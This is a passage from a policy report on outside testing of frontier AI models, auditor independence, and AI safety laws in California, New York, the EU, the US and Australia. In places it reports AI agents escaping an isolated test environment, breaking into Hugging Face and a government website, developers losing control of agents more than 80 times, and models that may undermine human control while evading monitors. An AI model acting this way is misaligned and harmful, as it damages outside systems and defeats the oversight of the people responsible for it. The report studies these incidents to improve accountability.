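An assessor needs access to more than a finished model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests just before release could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. A developer's staff may use a model long before the public does, and much of the risk depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, has an interest in recommending embedded evaluation because it wants to do that work. Its argument still fits the facts, because OpenAI was not running its monitors on the evaluations that led to the breach, and no test of a finished model would have revealed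 that.

Auditors also need expertise. Irene Solaiman, policy chief of Hugging Face, points out that an AI agent combines a model with other software, known as a harness, and that a good harness can let a weaker model outperform a stronger one. An auditor who tests only the model could therefore underestimate what it can do in use.

An assessor is independent if it loses nothing by reporting bad news. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially. One evaluator it names is Accenture, a consultancy that partnered with Anthropic in 2025 to help large companies use Claude. Accenture is far too big to depend on Anthropic's money, but it has a commercial reason to want Claude to look safe.

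Finally, an assessor needs the freedom to publish, and somebody has to act on what it finds.

### Three arrangements compared

Anthropic has let six METR employees into its offices. They use company equipment and have access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published a month later, announced narrower agreements with four organisations. Two government bodies, the British AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also test models by agreement with developers.

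| | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's embedded assessors | Government institutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk teams | Agreed separately with each assessor | Models that developers agree to share, often before release |
| Who chooses the assessor | Anthropic | OpenAI, which also approves Transluce's individual staff | Governments choose their staff, and developers decide whether to take part |
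| Who pays | METR has traditionally taken no fee from developers | Transluce takes no fee, and OpenAI pays for its computing | Taxpayers |
| Who can redact or delay | Anthropic can redact within set categories | OpenAI can redact confidential material and ask for delays | Detailed terms are largely unpublished |
| Power to stop a release | None | None | None under the agreements |

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September to give outside researchers "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Transluce, a non-profit research lab and one of the four assessors, also states in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Its staff have six weeks to study a handful of models, selected internal evaluations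 and many records from earlier runs. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether they get it. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

Apollo Research has a team of six at OpenAI for four months. It will look for signs that training rewards models for undermining human control, that models do so in tests or internal use, and that monitors would miss the reasoning behind it. METR can set its own priorities in examining OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, but the agreement limits the first phase to that run.

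Goodfire, the fourth organisation, studies the internal workings of models, and its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, compares this to contract work and cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined. Its work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it is the weakest of the four as an outside check.

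The government institutes are the most financially independent assessors, since no developer pays them. Governments can also draw on classified knowledge about weapons that private assessors lack. But the institutes need a developer's permission to test an unreleased model, so they depend on its goodwill for the most closely guarded models. OpenAI says in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025) that it gave outside testers early versions of its o3 model as well as the final candidates, and that it worked with both institutes. The institutes don't need permission to test a model that anyone can download, so the American institute could publish a critical evaluation of China's DeepSeek in 2025.

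Google and Meta also gave METR, an outside assessor, access to their most capable internal models. They did so in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenAI that produced METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Because one assessor examined all four companies, the results are easier to compare than four separate company reports would be.

Outside testing carries its own risks. All four of Anthropic's incidents happened in evaluations that an outside partner built. The British institute has reported unsanctioned behaviour by an agent during its own hacking tests of Claude Mythos 5. Assessors who run dangerous tests need the same containment measures as developers.

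### Who can redact or delay a report

Under the new arrangement, Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require METR to remove information in predefined categories, such as sensitive technical details. Anthropic also decides whether a passage belongs in one of those categories. Its reason for secrecy is that some information could help malicious actors or reveal commercial secrets, including how much computing power it uses. That is a fair reason to redact some details, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic should have the last word on a disputed passage. A third party that both sides trust could decide instead.

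OpenAI has similar rights. It can ask Apollo Research to redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. Security researchers often give software companies this time because publishing an unrepaired flaw would help attackers. The argument is weaker for a finding that a company's safety tests are poor, because that would help attackers much less.

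Transluce accepted a more serious restriction. It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though it will study at least one. Its public report would therefore omit any deceptive behaviour it found in such a model. People with authority over the company would still know, because Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

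The assessors have won the right to say publicly that a restriction affected their conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this "meta-transparency" and treats it as an essential part of the agreement. Readers can then discount a report that rests on hidden evidence, though they still cannot check that evidence.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR reviewed two parts of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, and both reviews show why access to the private text matters. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against human intentions. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the models it had in July. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and less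 on Anthropic's safeguards and training.

This is much less reassuring than good safeguards would be, because abilities grow with each new model. Jurkovic and colleagues called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The public version also left out examples that led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

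The October review was light, based only on the internal report. Anthropic could veto it or redact any part, because METR had agreed to the work before the new arrangement began. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions. Anthropic deserves credit for letting such a critical review appear. But when a company holds a veto, the public sees only the reviews it allows, so one published criticism does not show how the company would treat a harsher one.

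For the second review, published in November, METR saw the unredacted report and extensive private data. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the unredacted version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

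The public statement matched Anthropic's central estimate but did not show how close that estimate was to a factor of two. The same "not yet" would have been accurate for a factor of 1.3. This matters because a doubling in the rate of progress is part of Anthropic's threshold for automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

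### The dismissals at OpenAI

Assessors learn much from a company's employees, who know which tests went badly and which records to ask for. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. It called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation found they had broken policies on handling sensitive information, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

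The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, and said that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, all three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI replied that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

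Outsiders cannot tell which account is right without seeing the policies, the messages and the investigation's findings. Both accounts could be partly true, since an employee can break a rule on confidential information while telling an assessor something it ought to know. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell METR.

OpenAI's later agreement with Apollo Research bars Apollo from publishing information from employee discussions unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. The rule protects OpenAI from having an employee's mistake or rumour published as fact, but it also means that an employee's warning about something the assessors cannot verify themselves will reach the public only if OpenAI agrees. A written list of what staff may tell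 assessors, agreed before the work starts, would protect both the company's secrets and the employees.

### When the audited company picks the auditor

An auditor has a reason to please the company that hires it. Suppose an AI developer pays an auditor $2 million a year and would normally keep it for another five years. If a damaging report creates a 50% chance that the developer will switch auditors, writing one costs the auditor an average of $5 million in fees. If a misleadingly favourable report has a 5% chance of being exposed, the auditor still gains by writing it unless exposure would cost it more than $100 million. With a 20% chance of exposure, that threshold falls to $25 million. If the developer cannot replace the auditor, the auditor loses no fees by reporting honestly.

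Economists tested a way of changing these incentives in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Its pollution regulator required certain factories to have their emissions audited, and each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year randomised trial with 473 factories. About half kept the old system. For the rest, the researchers and the regulator made several changes:

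- They assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central fund.
- Other technicians repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements, a procedure known as a back-check.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particulates (fine solids in smoke). Independent measurements showed that 59% did. Suspiciously many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory complied. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and were more honest under the new one, which suggests that they already knew how to measure pollution and that the new incentives made them more honest.

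Emissions from factories under the new system also fell by about 0.2 standard deviations compared with the others, and the heaviest polluters made the largest cuts. This is stronger evidence than the studies of Responsible Care could provide, because the researchers assigned factories to the two groups at random. But the factories received the changes as a package, so the trial cannot show how much assigning auditors at random would achieve without back-checks or central payment. The factories also had reason to fear the regulator, which received the audit reports and could impose penalties.

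| Feature | Reformed audits in Gujarat | AI assessments in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | Random | The developer chooses private assessors |
| Payment | Fixed fee from a central fund | Ranges from no fee to payment by the developer |
| Repeat checks | Random sample of readings | No regular system |
| Measure | Legal limits on emissions | Few agreed limits |
| Recipient with power to punish | State regulator | Usually none |

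AI assessors have made the most progress toward independence on payment. Transluce takes no fee from OpenAI, and METR has long avoided fees from developers, although both use computing power or model access that developers supply. Even an unpaid assessor still depends on the developer, which can withdraw the access that the assessor needs for its research and influence.

Back-checks would be fairly easy to add. OpenAI's four assessors have different tasks, so none routinely repeats another's work. A government institute could rerun a random fifth of an assessor's tests. If it chose each test independently, an assessor that misreported ten tests would have an 89% chance of having at least one rechecked. Assigning assessors at random would be harder while only a handful of organisations can do the work, but even a random choice among three qualified assessors would stop a developer from picking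 the most lenient.

### Who counts as a qualified auditor?

The White House Accord leaves this question open. Desai warns that an audit firm might help design a developer's safety controls and then audit them, or agree to a task so narrow that it excludes the serious risks. Customers could read the firm's favourable report as approval of the whole system. Desai, whose own firm sells accredited audits, wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial ties, published methods and independent review of auditors' work.

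Several outside auditing schemes are starting to make up for weak self-enforcement. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for bodies that certify AI management systems. The American accountants' institute (AICPA) and a company called AIUC now jointly offer a service that combines an established audit of a company's controls with quarterly technical tests of its AI agents. Both schemes mainly help businesses that buy or use AI, and neither was designed to judge whether an unreleased frontier model might deceive its developer.

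Two other efforts address that problem more directly. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of assessors, has published AEF-1, a standard on the minimum conditions for independent evaluations, and Transluce will use it to report the terms it worked under. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four levels of assurance, from a limited audit of one system to continuous checks that would work even if the company tried to deceive the auditor. Labels like these could stop companies from presenting a brief inspection as a thorough one.

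Accreditation alone is not enough to make auditors honest. The auditors who produced the false reports in Gujarat were competent and already held state certificates, but the factories chose and paid them.

Agreeing on methods may be harder than finding honest auditors. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of auditing and verification puts "the cart before the horse", because nobody has a settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. Models can do well on a test of good behaviour because they were trained to pass it. An auditor in Gujarat could compare a reading with a legal limit, but METR had to give a best guess. This reliance on judgement is a reason to publish as much evidence as possible, so that other researchers can challenge an assessor's conclusions. It also means that, for now, an auditor can confirm more reliably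 that a monitor was running than that a model is safe.

### Who acts on the findings?

Anthropic has compared METR's role with that of resident bank examiners, who work inside the banks they oversee. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that the comparison fails because METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic and has only authority that Anthropic can revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR.

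The objection about social ties is reasonable, but such ties are hard to avoid in a small field, and METR's reviews of Anthropic were critical despite them. The objection about authority is more serious. US bank examiners, by contrast, work for agencies that can order a bank to change its practices. One of those agencies, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, gets most of its budget from fees on the banks it supervises. Those fees do less harm than fees from an ordinary client would, because a bank cannot choose or dismiss its examiners.

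METR can only persuade, so its reviews may embarrass Anthropic, inform the company's board or give legislators a reason to act, but Anthropic can still disagree with a finding that it may have crossed a threshold. OpenAI's assessors can take disputes to its executives and then to the board's safety committee, but the decision stays within OpenAI. The nuclear industry's inspectors had a stronger position at Peach Bottom because a federal regulator could shut the plant when the owner did not respond.

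Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. Public funding would help assessors that don't accept developers' fees hire more people. But they would be as independent as bank examiners only if the developer could no longer choose them, end their access or decide what they must redact.

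## Are binding laws faster and more even?

Legislators can bind unwilling developers and give officials powers that invited assessors lack. By December 2026, California and the European Union had laws on frontier AI in force, and New York's was due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The state laws still rely heavily on self-regulation, because the main rules they enforce are those each company writes for itself.

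### How a company's promise becomes a legal duty

California enacted S.B. 53 quickly. Senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill on 7 January 2025, and it became law on 29 September, according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models*. It took effect on 1 January 2026, just under a year after its introduction. California took about 23 months to get a law into effect if we count from February 2024, when Wiener introduced S.B. 1047, the stricter bill that the governor vetoed.

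The law's main duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. They must write, publish and follow a safety framework for catastrophic risks. The framework must describe how the company incorporates national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices", according to CalMatters, a news organisation that tracks California bills. The law therefore gives standards such as ISO/IEC 42001 a small role but doesn't make any of them compulsory.

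Under the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), a company breaks the law if it violates its own framework or misleads the public about following it. The attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation, without having to prove that the breach hurt anyone. Before 2026, the company would have risked little more than bad publicity unless a regulator could show that it had deceived consumers.

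The change matters most for precise promises. If xAI had released its coding model in January 2026 instead of August 2025, the attorney general could have compared the model's score for lying with the limit in xAI's framework and asked a court for a penalty. A judge, not xAI, would have decided whether the limit applied to coding models.

A vague promise is much harder to enforce. OpenAI's framework requires the company to "sufficiently minimize" certain risks. To win a case about that phrase, the attorney general would have to prove how much was sufficient, and many of the people best qualified to answer that question work for OpenAI.

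S.B. 53 therefore gives companies a reason to promise less. They can also rewrite their frameworks, as long as they publish the new text and their reasons within 30 days of a material change. OpenAI and Anthropic both keep separate documents for their legal duties, so they may be able to leave their firmest promises out of the text the state enforces. Competition also pushes companies to promise less, so it is hard to tell whether the law has already made any of them more cautious.

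Under S.B. 53, the same conduct can also be legal at one company and illegal at another, because the law gives every company the same enforcer but leaves their rules as different as before. For example, if two developers continue training equally dangerous models and only one promised in its framework to stop, only that developer violates its framework.

New York's RAISE Act was originally stricter. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it. She thought the original imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the final version on 27 March 2026. It uses California's thresholds for computing power and revenue, and will take effect about 22 months after legislators introduced the bill.

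The New York law could be stronger than California's in two ways. It requires developers to report a qualifying safety incident within 72 hours, while California usually allows 15 days. Both states shorten the limit to 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The New York law also gives rulemaking power to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). If the office used that power to specify what a framework must contain, companies would have less room to be vague.

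Illinois approved a similar law, S.B. 315, in 2026. It is the only one of the three that requires developers to have an outside evaluation. California and New York require them only to disclose whether they used an outside evaluator.

### The first dispute under S.B. 53

The first public allegation under the California law came within six weeks of the law taking effect. The Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards against misaligned behaviour that OpenAI's own framework required for a model rated High for cybersecurity. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the case could become the law's first test.

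OpenAI said it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53". It still interpreted the safeguards as necessary only for models that could also work independently for long periods. Indirect tests and its experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, had found no such ability in this model. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked this ability, because one of OpenAI's less advanced models had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

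A court would first have to decide what the framework meant. OpenAI called the wording ambiguous and had explained its narrower reading in the model's safety report, which makes it harder to accuse the company of hiding anything. But OpenAI had not changed the framework before the release, and Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said the original text did not look ambiguous to him.

The case also shows how strict enforcement could discourage caution. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* states that the company had no definitive evidence that the model reached the High threshold. OpenAI rated it High anyway, which triggered the disputed duty. A company that expects a lawsuit after a cautious rating may choose a lower one next time. The attorney general could reduce this risk by seeking small penalties when a company has erred on the side of caution and by scrutinizing low ratings more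 closely.

The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would not confirm or deny an investigation. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, thought a breach would be particularly embarrassing because S.B. 53 requires so little of companies, which choose their own safety plans and can change them.

### The lawsuits over Hugging Face

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, about four months after the company disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws, both much older than S.B. 53. Bonta alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, failed to follow its internal policies, and misled the public about its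 safeguards.

The older laws have practical advantages for the state. S.B. 53 provides for a fine, while Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). S.B. 53's incident reporting rules mainly concern events that cause injury or other serious harm, so they may not cover the break-in. The older laws can also make a voluntary promise enforceable, since a company that advertises strict monitoring but does not carry it out may be deceiving its customers.

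OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. It said it had published detailed technical and independent reports since the incident and had strengthened its safeguards. The case was less than three weeks old in early December, so the allegations remained unproven.

The investigation has already produced new information. According to the complaint, OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing. But the complaint accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. If that is true, even an official with the legal power to demand evidence can struggle to get it from an unwilling company.

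In the same month, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen and two other non-profit groups brought a broader case against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) argues that none of the companies has a reliable way to control its AI systems, and it quotes the companies' own warnings as evidence. Anthropic, for example, had told investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident.

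This suit treats the leading developers alike, but private groups suing under California's unfair-competition law must also show that they lost money or property because of the conduct they object to. They cannot use the new AI laws instead, because only the attorney general can sue for penalties under S.B. 53 and the RAISE Act gives private parties no right to sue, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*.

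### California's move towards mandatory standards

In September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws on outside audits of AI. S.B. 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems, and A.B. 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for their independence and integrity. MLex (2026) described the laws as a first step towards audit requirements. A June version of S.B. 813 gave the state until January 2028 to start choosing and regulating the assessors, but Newsom has ordered agencies to move faster.

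On 18 November the state went further and published recommendations for a much stronger law. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) lists the main proposals:

- The state would set baseline standards for all AI companies.
- Companies would have to undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment.
- Companies would need verified procedures for shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.
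- The state could cap the use of AI to design its own successors.

State-written standards would fix the main weakness of S.B. 53, because a company could no longer avoid a duty by leaving it out of its framework. The proposals would also let the state act before a dangerous release, whereas a fine comes afterwards.

These are only recommendations, however, and Newsom's term ends in January 2027. The legislature may also scale them back. It dropped independent audits from S.B. 53 in 2025, and Newsom vetoed the 2024 bill that would have required developers to be able to shut a model down. He objected mainly that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security". Standards for all developers would address that objection, but they would also apply to small companies that have so far avoided most of the cost.

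### Europe's duties for general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which do not depend on the delayed European standards. The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and legislators had to add most of these rules during the negotiations. The rules began to apply on 2 August 2025, more than four years after the proposal, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year.

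All providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documents and have a copyright policy. Stricter duties apply to models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, and to smaller models that the European AI Office designates as risky. Their providers must evaluate the models, assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. The Act states these four duties only broadly, so the details are in a Code of Practice that companies can choose to sign.

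Independent experts wrote the Code after consulting companies, academics and civil society. They published it in July 2025, about ten weeks late but within ten months of starting. The first harmonised standard for the AI Act took 41 months to gain legal effect. The experts were faster partly because, as with NIST's guidance, competitors did not have to agree on the final wording. Their legal task was also easier, because the Code brings no presumption of conformity.

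Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole Code in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, not the ones on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign, saying that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. Meta still has the same legal duties under the Act as the others and must show in some other way that it meets them, whereas a purely voluntary scheme would have left it with no further obligations.

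The Code's requirements for outside evaluation go further than the Act's. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chaired the Code's working group on technical risk mitigation, has insisted that companies should not "grade their own homework". Signatories must use independent evaluators unless the model is similar to one already considered safe enough, or they cannot find suitable experts. The second exception could matter a great deal while so few organisations can do the work.

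The Code also sets firmer deadlines for reporting incidents than the state laws do. Companies have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. OpenAI took 29 days to tell Australia about a breach it had recorded by 12 August. A five-day rule would have required a report by 17 August, although the Code's reports go to European authorities and might not have reached the Australian agency.

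Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models, order a provider to restrict or withdraw a model, and impose fines. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Four months is too short to judge how the Commission will use these powers. Under the EU's law on online platforms, it opened an investigation into the social network X in December 2023 and fined it two years later.

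### Federal action in the United States, and Australia's plan

The US government came close to requiring approval for new models in 2026. In April, Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, then said the administration was studying an order under which such models would be released only "after they've been proven safe". According to CSIS, the order that followed in June created only a voluntary framework for giving the government access to models before release.

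The administration used compulsion that same month, but under a different power, export control. A directive issued on 12 June barred non-citizens from using Mythos and Fable, another Anthropic model. Anthropic withdrew both models and restored them on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice, even though the June order disclaims any licensing requirement.

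A developer that has seen the government block a rival's models has good reason to accept a "voluntary" request. No other authority discussed here has forced a frontier developer to withdraw a model. But a company cannot prepare for a test when nobody has published the standard for passing it, and outsiders cannot tell whether officials treat companies alike. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

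Australia is planning a law with published duties. On 10 November 2026, about seven weeks after the public learned that an OpenAI agent had entered a government website, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced a new AI safety regulator. Companies will have to report security incidents and allow independent evaluation of their models, according to Business Standard's *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies* (2026). The government also accepted a review's proposal for a "failure to prevent" offence, which would apply to companies that fail to take reasonable steps to stop their models from doing harm, regardless of what they had promised. The government was still drafting the legislation at the time, so the seven weeks measure only how quickly it announced its plans.

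### The regimes compared

| | California, S.B. 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU rules for general-purpose models | US federal action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the rules | Each company, within the law's outline | Each company, but a state office can add rules | Legislators, with details in an expert-written code | The administration, largely in private |
| Time from proposal to force | 12 months | 22 months | 51 months, plus 12 before enforcement | About two months |
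| Who has the main duties | Developers above 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | The same | Providers above 10²⁵ operations, or whose models the AI Office designates | Any company that agrees to take part or receives an order |
| Who checks | The company, then the attorney general | The company, then the new office and the attorney general | The company, then the AI Office | Federal testers |
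| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Loss of the right to offer a model to foreigners |
| Use by early December 2026 | One public allegation, with no confirmed investigation | Not yet in force | Enforcement powers four months old | Blocked two Anthropic models in June |

For a large company, the maximum penalties in California and the EU differ greatly. Suppose a developer gains $30 million by skipping a test that its framework requires, with a one-in-four chance of being caught. The fine must exceed $120 million to make skipping the test unprofitable on average. At $1 million per violation, California would have to prove more than 120 violations. The EU's maximum fine would exceed $120 million for any company with a worldwide turnover above $4 billion. State penalties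 may still have some effect through publicity and the cost of a trial, but the fines alone are unlikely to deter a leading developer.

The laws also cover different numbers of models. CSIS cites May 2026 estimates by the research group Epoch AI of three models above 10²⁶ operations and around 15 more between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. On those figures, the EU's strictest tier covered about six times as many models as the American thresholds did. The true numbers may be higher, because developers often keep the computing power used for their newest models secret. This secrecy also makes enforcement harder, since the state may not know which companies the law covers unless they tell it.

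### The case against relying on law

Laws often become weaker on their way through a legislature. New York's amendments to the RAISE Act cut the maximum penalties by 90%, from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026*. Legislators also removed whistleblower protections and a requirement for outside evaluation. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee recorded that S.B. 53 had lost its independent audits, due from 2030, and gained a higher revenue threshold "to address opposition concerns". Legislators can weaken rules to win support, as committees do when they write consensus standards.

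Some of these changes improved the laws. An early version of the RAISE Act had a rule for distilled models, which developers train on the outputs of larger ones. Legislators probably added it in response to DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025. The rule would have missed equally powerful small models made by other methods, and the final text left it out. Laws are harder to correct than company policies, so early mistakes like this can be serious. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) call this an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early can entrench bad rules but waiting can leave the public exposed. They defend S.B. 53 as a way to gather evidence while companies still choose their own methods.

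Companies may also shape laws to suit themselves. In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen S.B. 53, which it had lobbied against a year earlier. It wanted the law to require stronger cybersecurity and monitoring of models during training and evaluation. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, warned that such rules could create a "moat" by imposing costs that smaller rivals could not afford. OpenAI had made the same point about small companies when it opposed state rules.

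This is weak evidence of capture. Companies with less than $500 million in revenue are exempt from S.B. 53's main duties, so small rivals would face the new costs only if legislators lowered that threshold. The proposed rule also addresses the gap in OpenAI's monitoring before the Hugging Face breach. Kimura accepted that the rules might both help OpenAI and be necessary.

Governments are also short of experts. California's incident reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, which is better known for its work on wildfires and earthquakes, and New York put a financial regulator in charge of its law. Few people understand frontier AI, and they move between employers. One contributor to *Trust but Verify* has since joined that California office, another has joined Anthropic, and a third has joined OpenAI. Such moves can spread knowledge, but officials who hope to work for a developer later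 may be reluctant to offend it. S.B. 53 also exempts incident reports from the state's public-records law, so outside experts cannot easily check how well officials handle them.

Officials can enforce laws selectively, too. Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their models had reached outside systems, but Bonta sued only OpenAI. He may have had good reasons, since OpenAI's models broke out of an isolated environment and a prosecutor can't bring every case at once. The federal export directive is more troubling because it named one company's models and came without a public standard that other companies could apply to their own.

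Companies respond to laws unevenly as well. Another California law, A.B. 2013, requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. OpenAI and Anthropic did so, while xAI asked a federal court to block the law, arguing that it exposes trade secrets and violates freedom of speech. Sokhansanj, a legal commentator, warns that opponents could use the same arguments against other AI transparency laws. A December 2025 executive order also created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the administration wants Congress to override them.

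### Where law has done better so far

Law has a clear advantage in coverage. Meta could refuse to sign the Code of Practice but could not opt out of the AI Act, and a developer above California's thresholds must publish a framework whether or not it signed the voluntary commitments in Seoul. This removes the easiest form of free-riding, in which a leading company declines to join, though smaller developers and those that stay out of a market can still escape its rules.

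Laws have also been faster than consensus standards in several cases, though legislatures are not always quick. California finished its law in a year by leaving the technical content to companies, while the EU, which wrote the duties itself, took more than four years. A public authority can get detailed rules written within a year if it gives the drafting to independent experts, as happened with the Code of Practice. A company can still change its own policy faster than any of these processes.

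Legal compulsion has produced results that voluntary schemes have not. The attorney general's inquiry revealed OpenAI's count of more than 80 losses of control, and the export directive took two models off the market within weeks. Both results came from existing consumer and export laws, not the new AI safety laws. This suggests that governments can act before they have perfect AI legislation, but also that the new state laws are still unproven.

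It is too early to say whether S.B. 53 makes companies keep their promises or merely write weaker ones. Researchers could find out by counting how many frameworks from before and after January 2026 contain numerical limits and firm commitments to stop. They could also compare Illinois, which requires developers to have outside evaluations, with California, where developers can choose. However, the same few companies operate in both states, so an evaluation that Illinois requires may also protect Californians.

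## Would an industry authority modelled on financial self-regulation work?

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a private body, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, that would write common safety rules for the most capable models. They based it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private organisation that polices American stockbrokers. Every brokerage has to belong to FINRA, and a federal agency approves its rules. The plan that became public in September 2026 included neither compulsory membership nor federal approval of the rules.

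### How the plan lost its government supervisor

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, set out the original idea in July 2026 in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He proposed a US standards body under federal oversight, funded mostly by industry. The body would choose benchmarks to decide which models counted as frontier models. Developers would submit these models up to 30 days before release, and testers would look for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and biology and for signs of deception.

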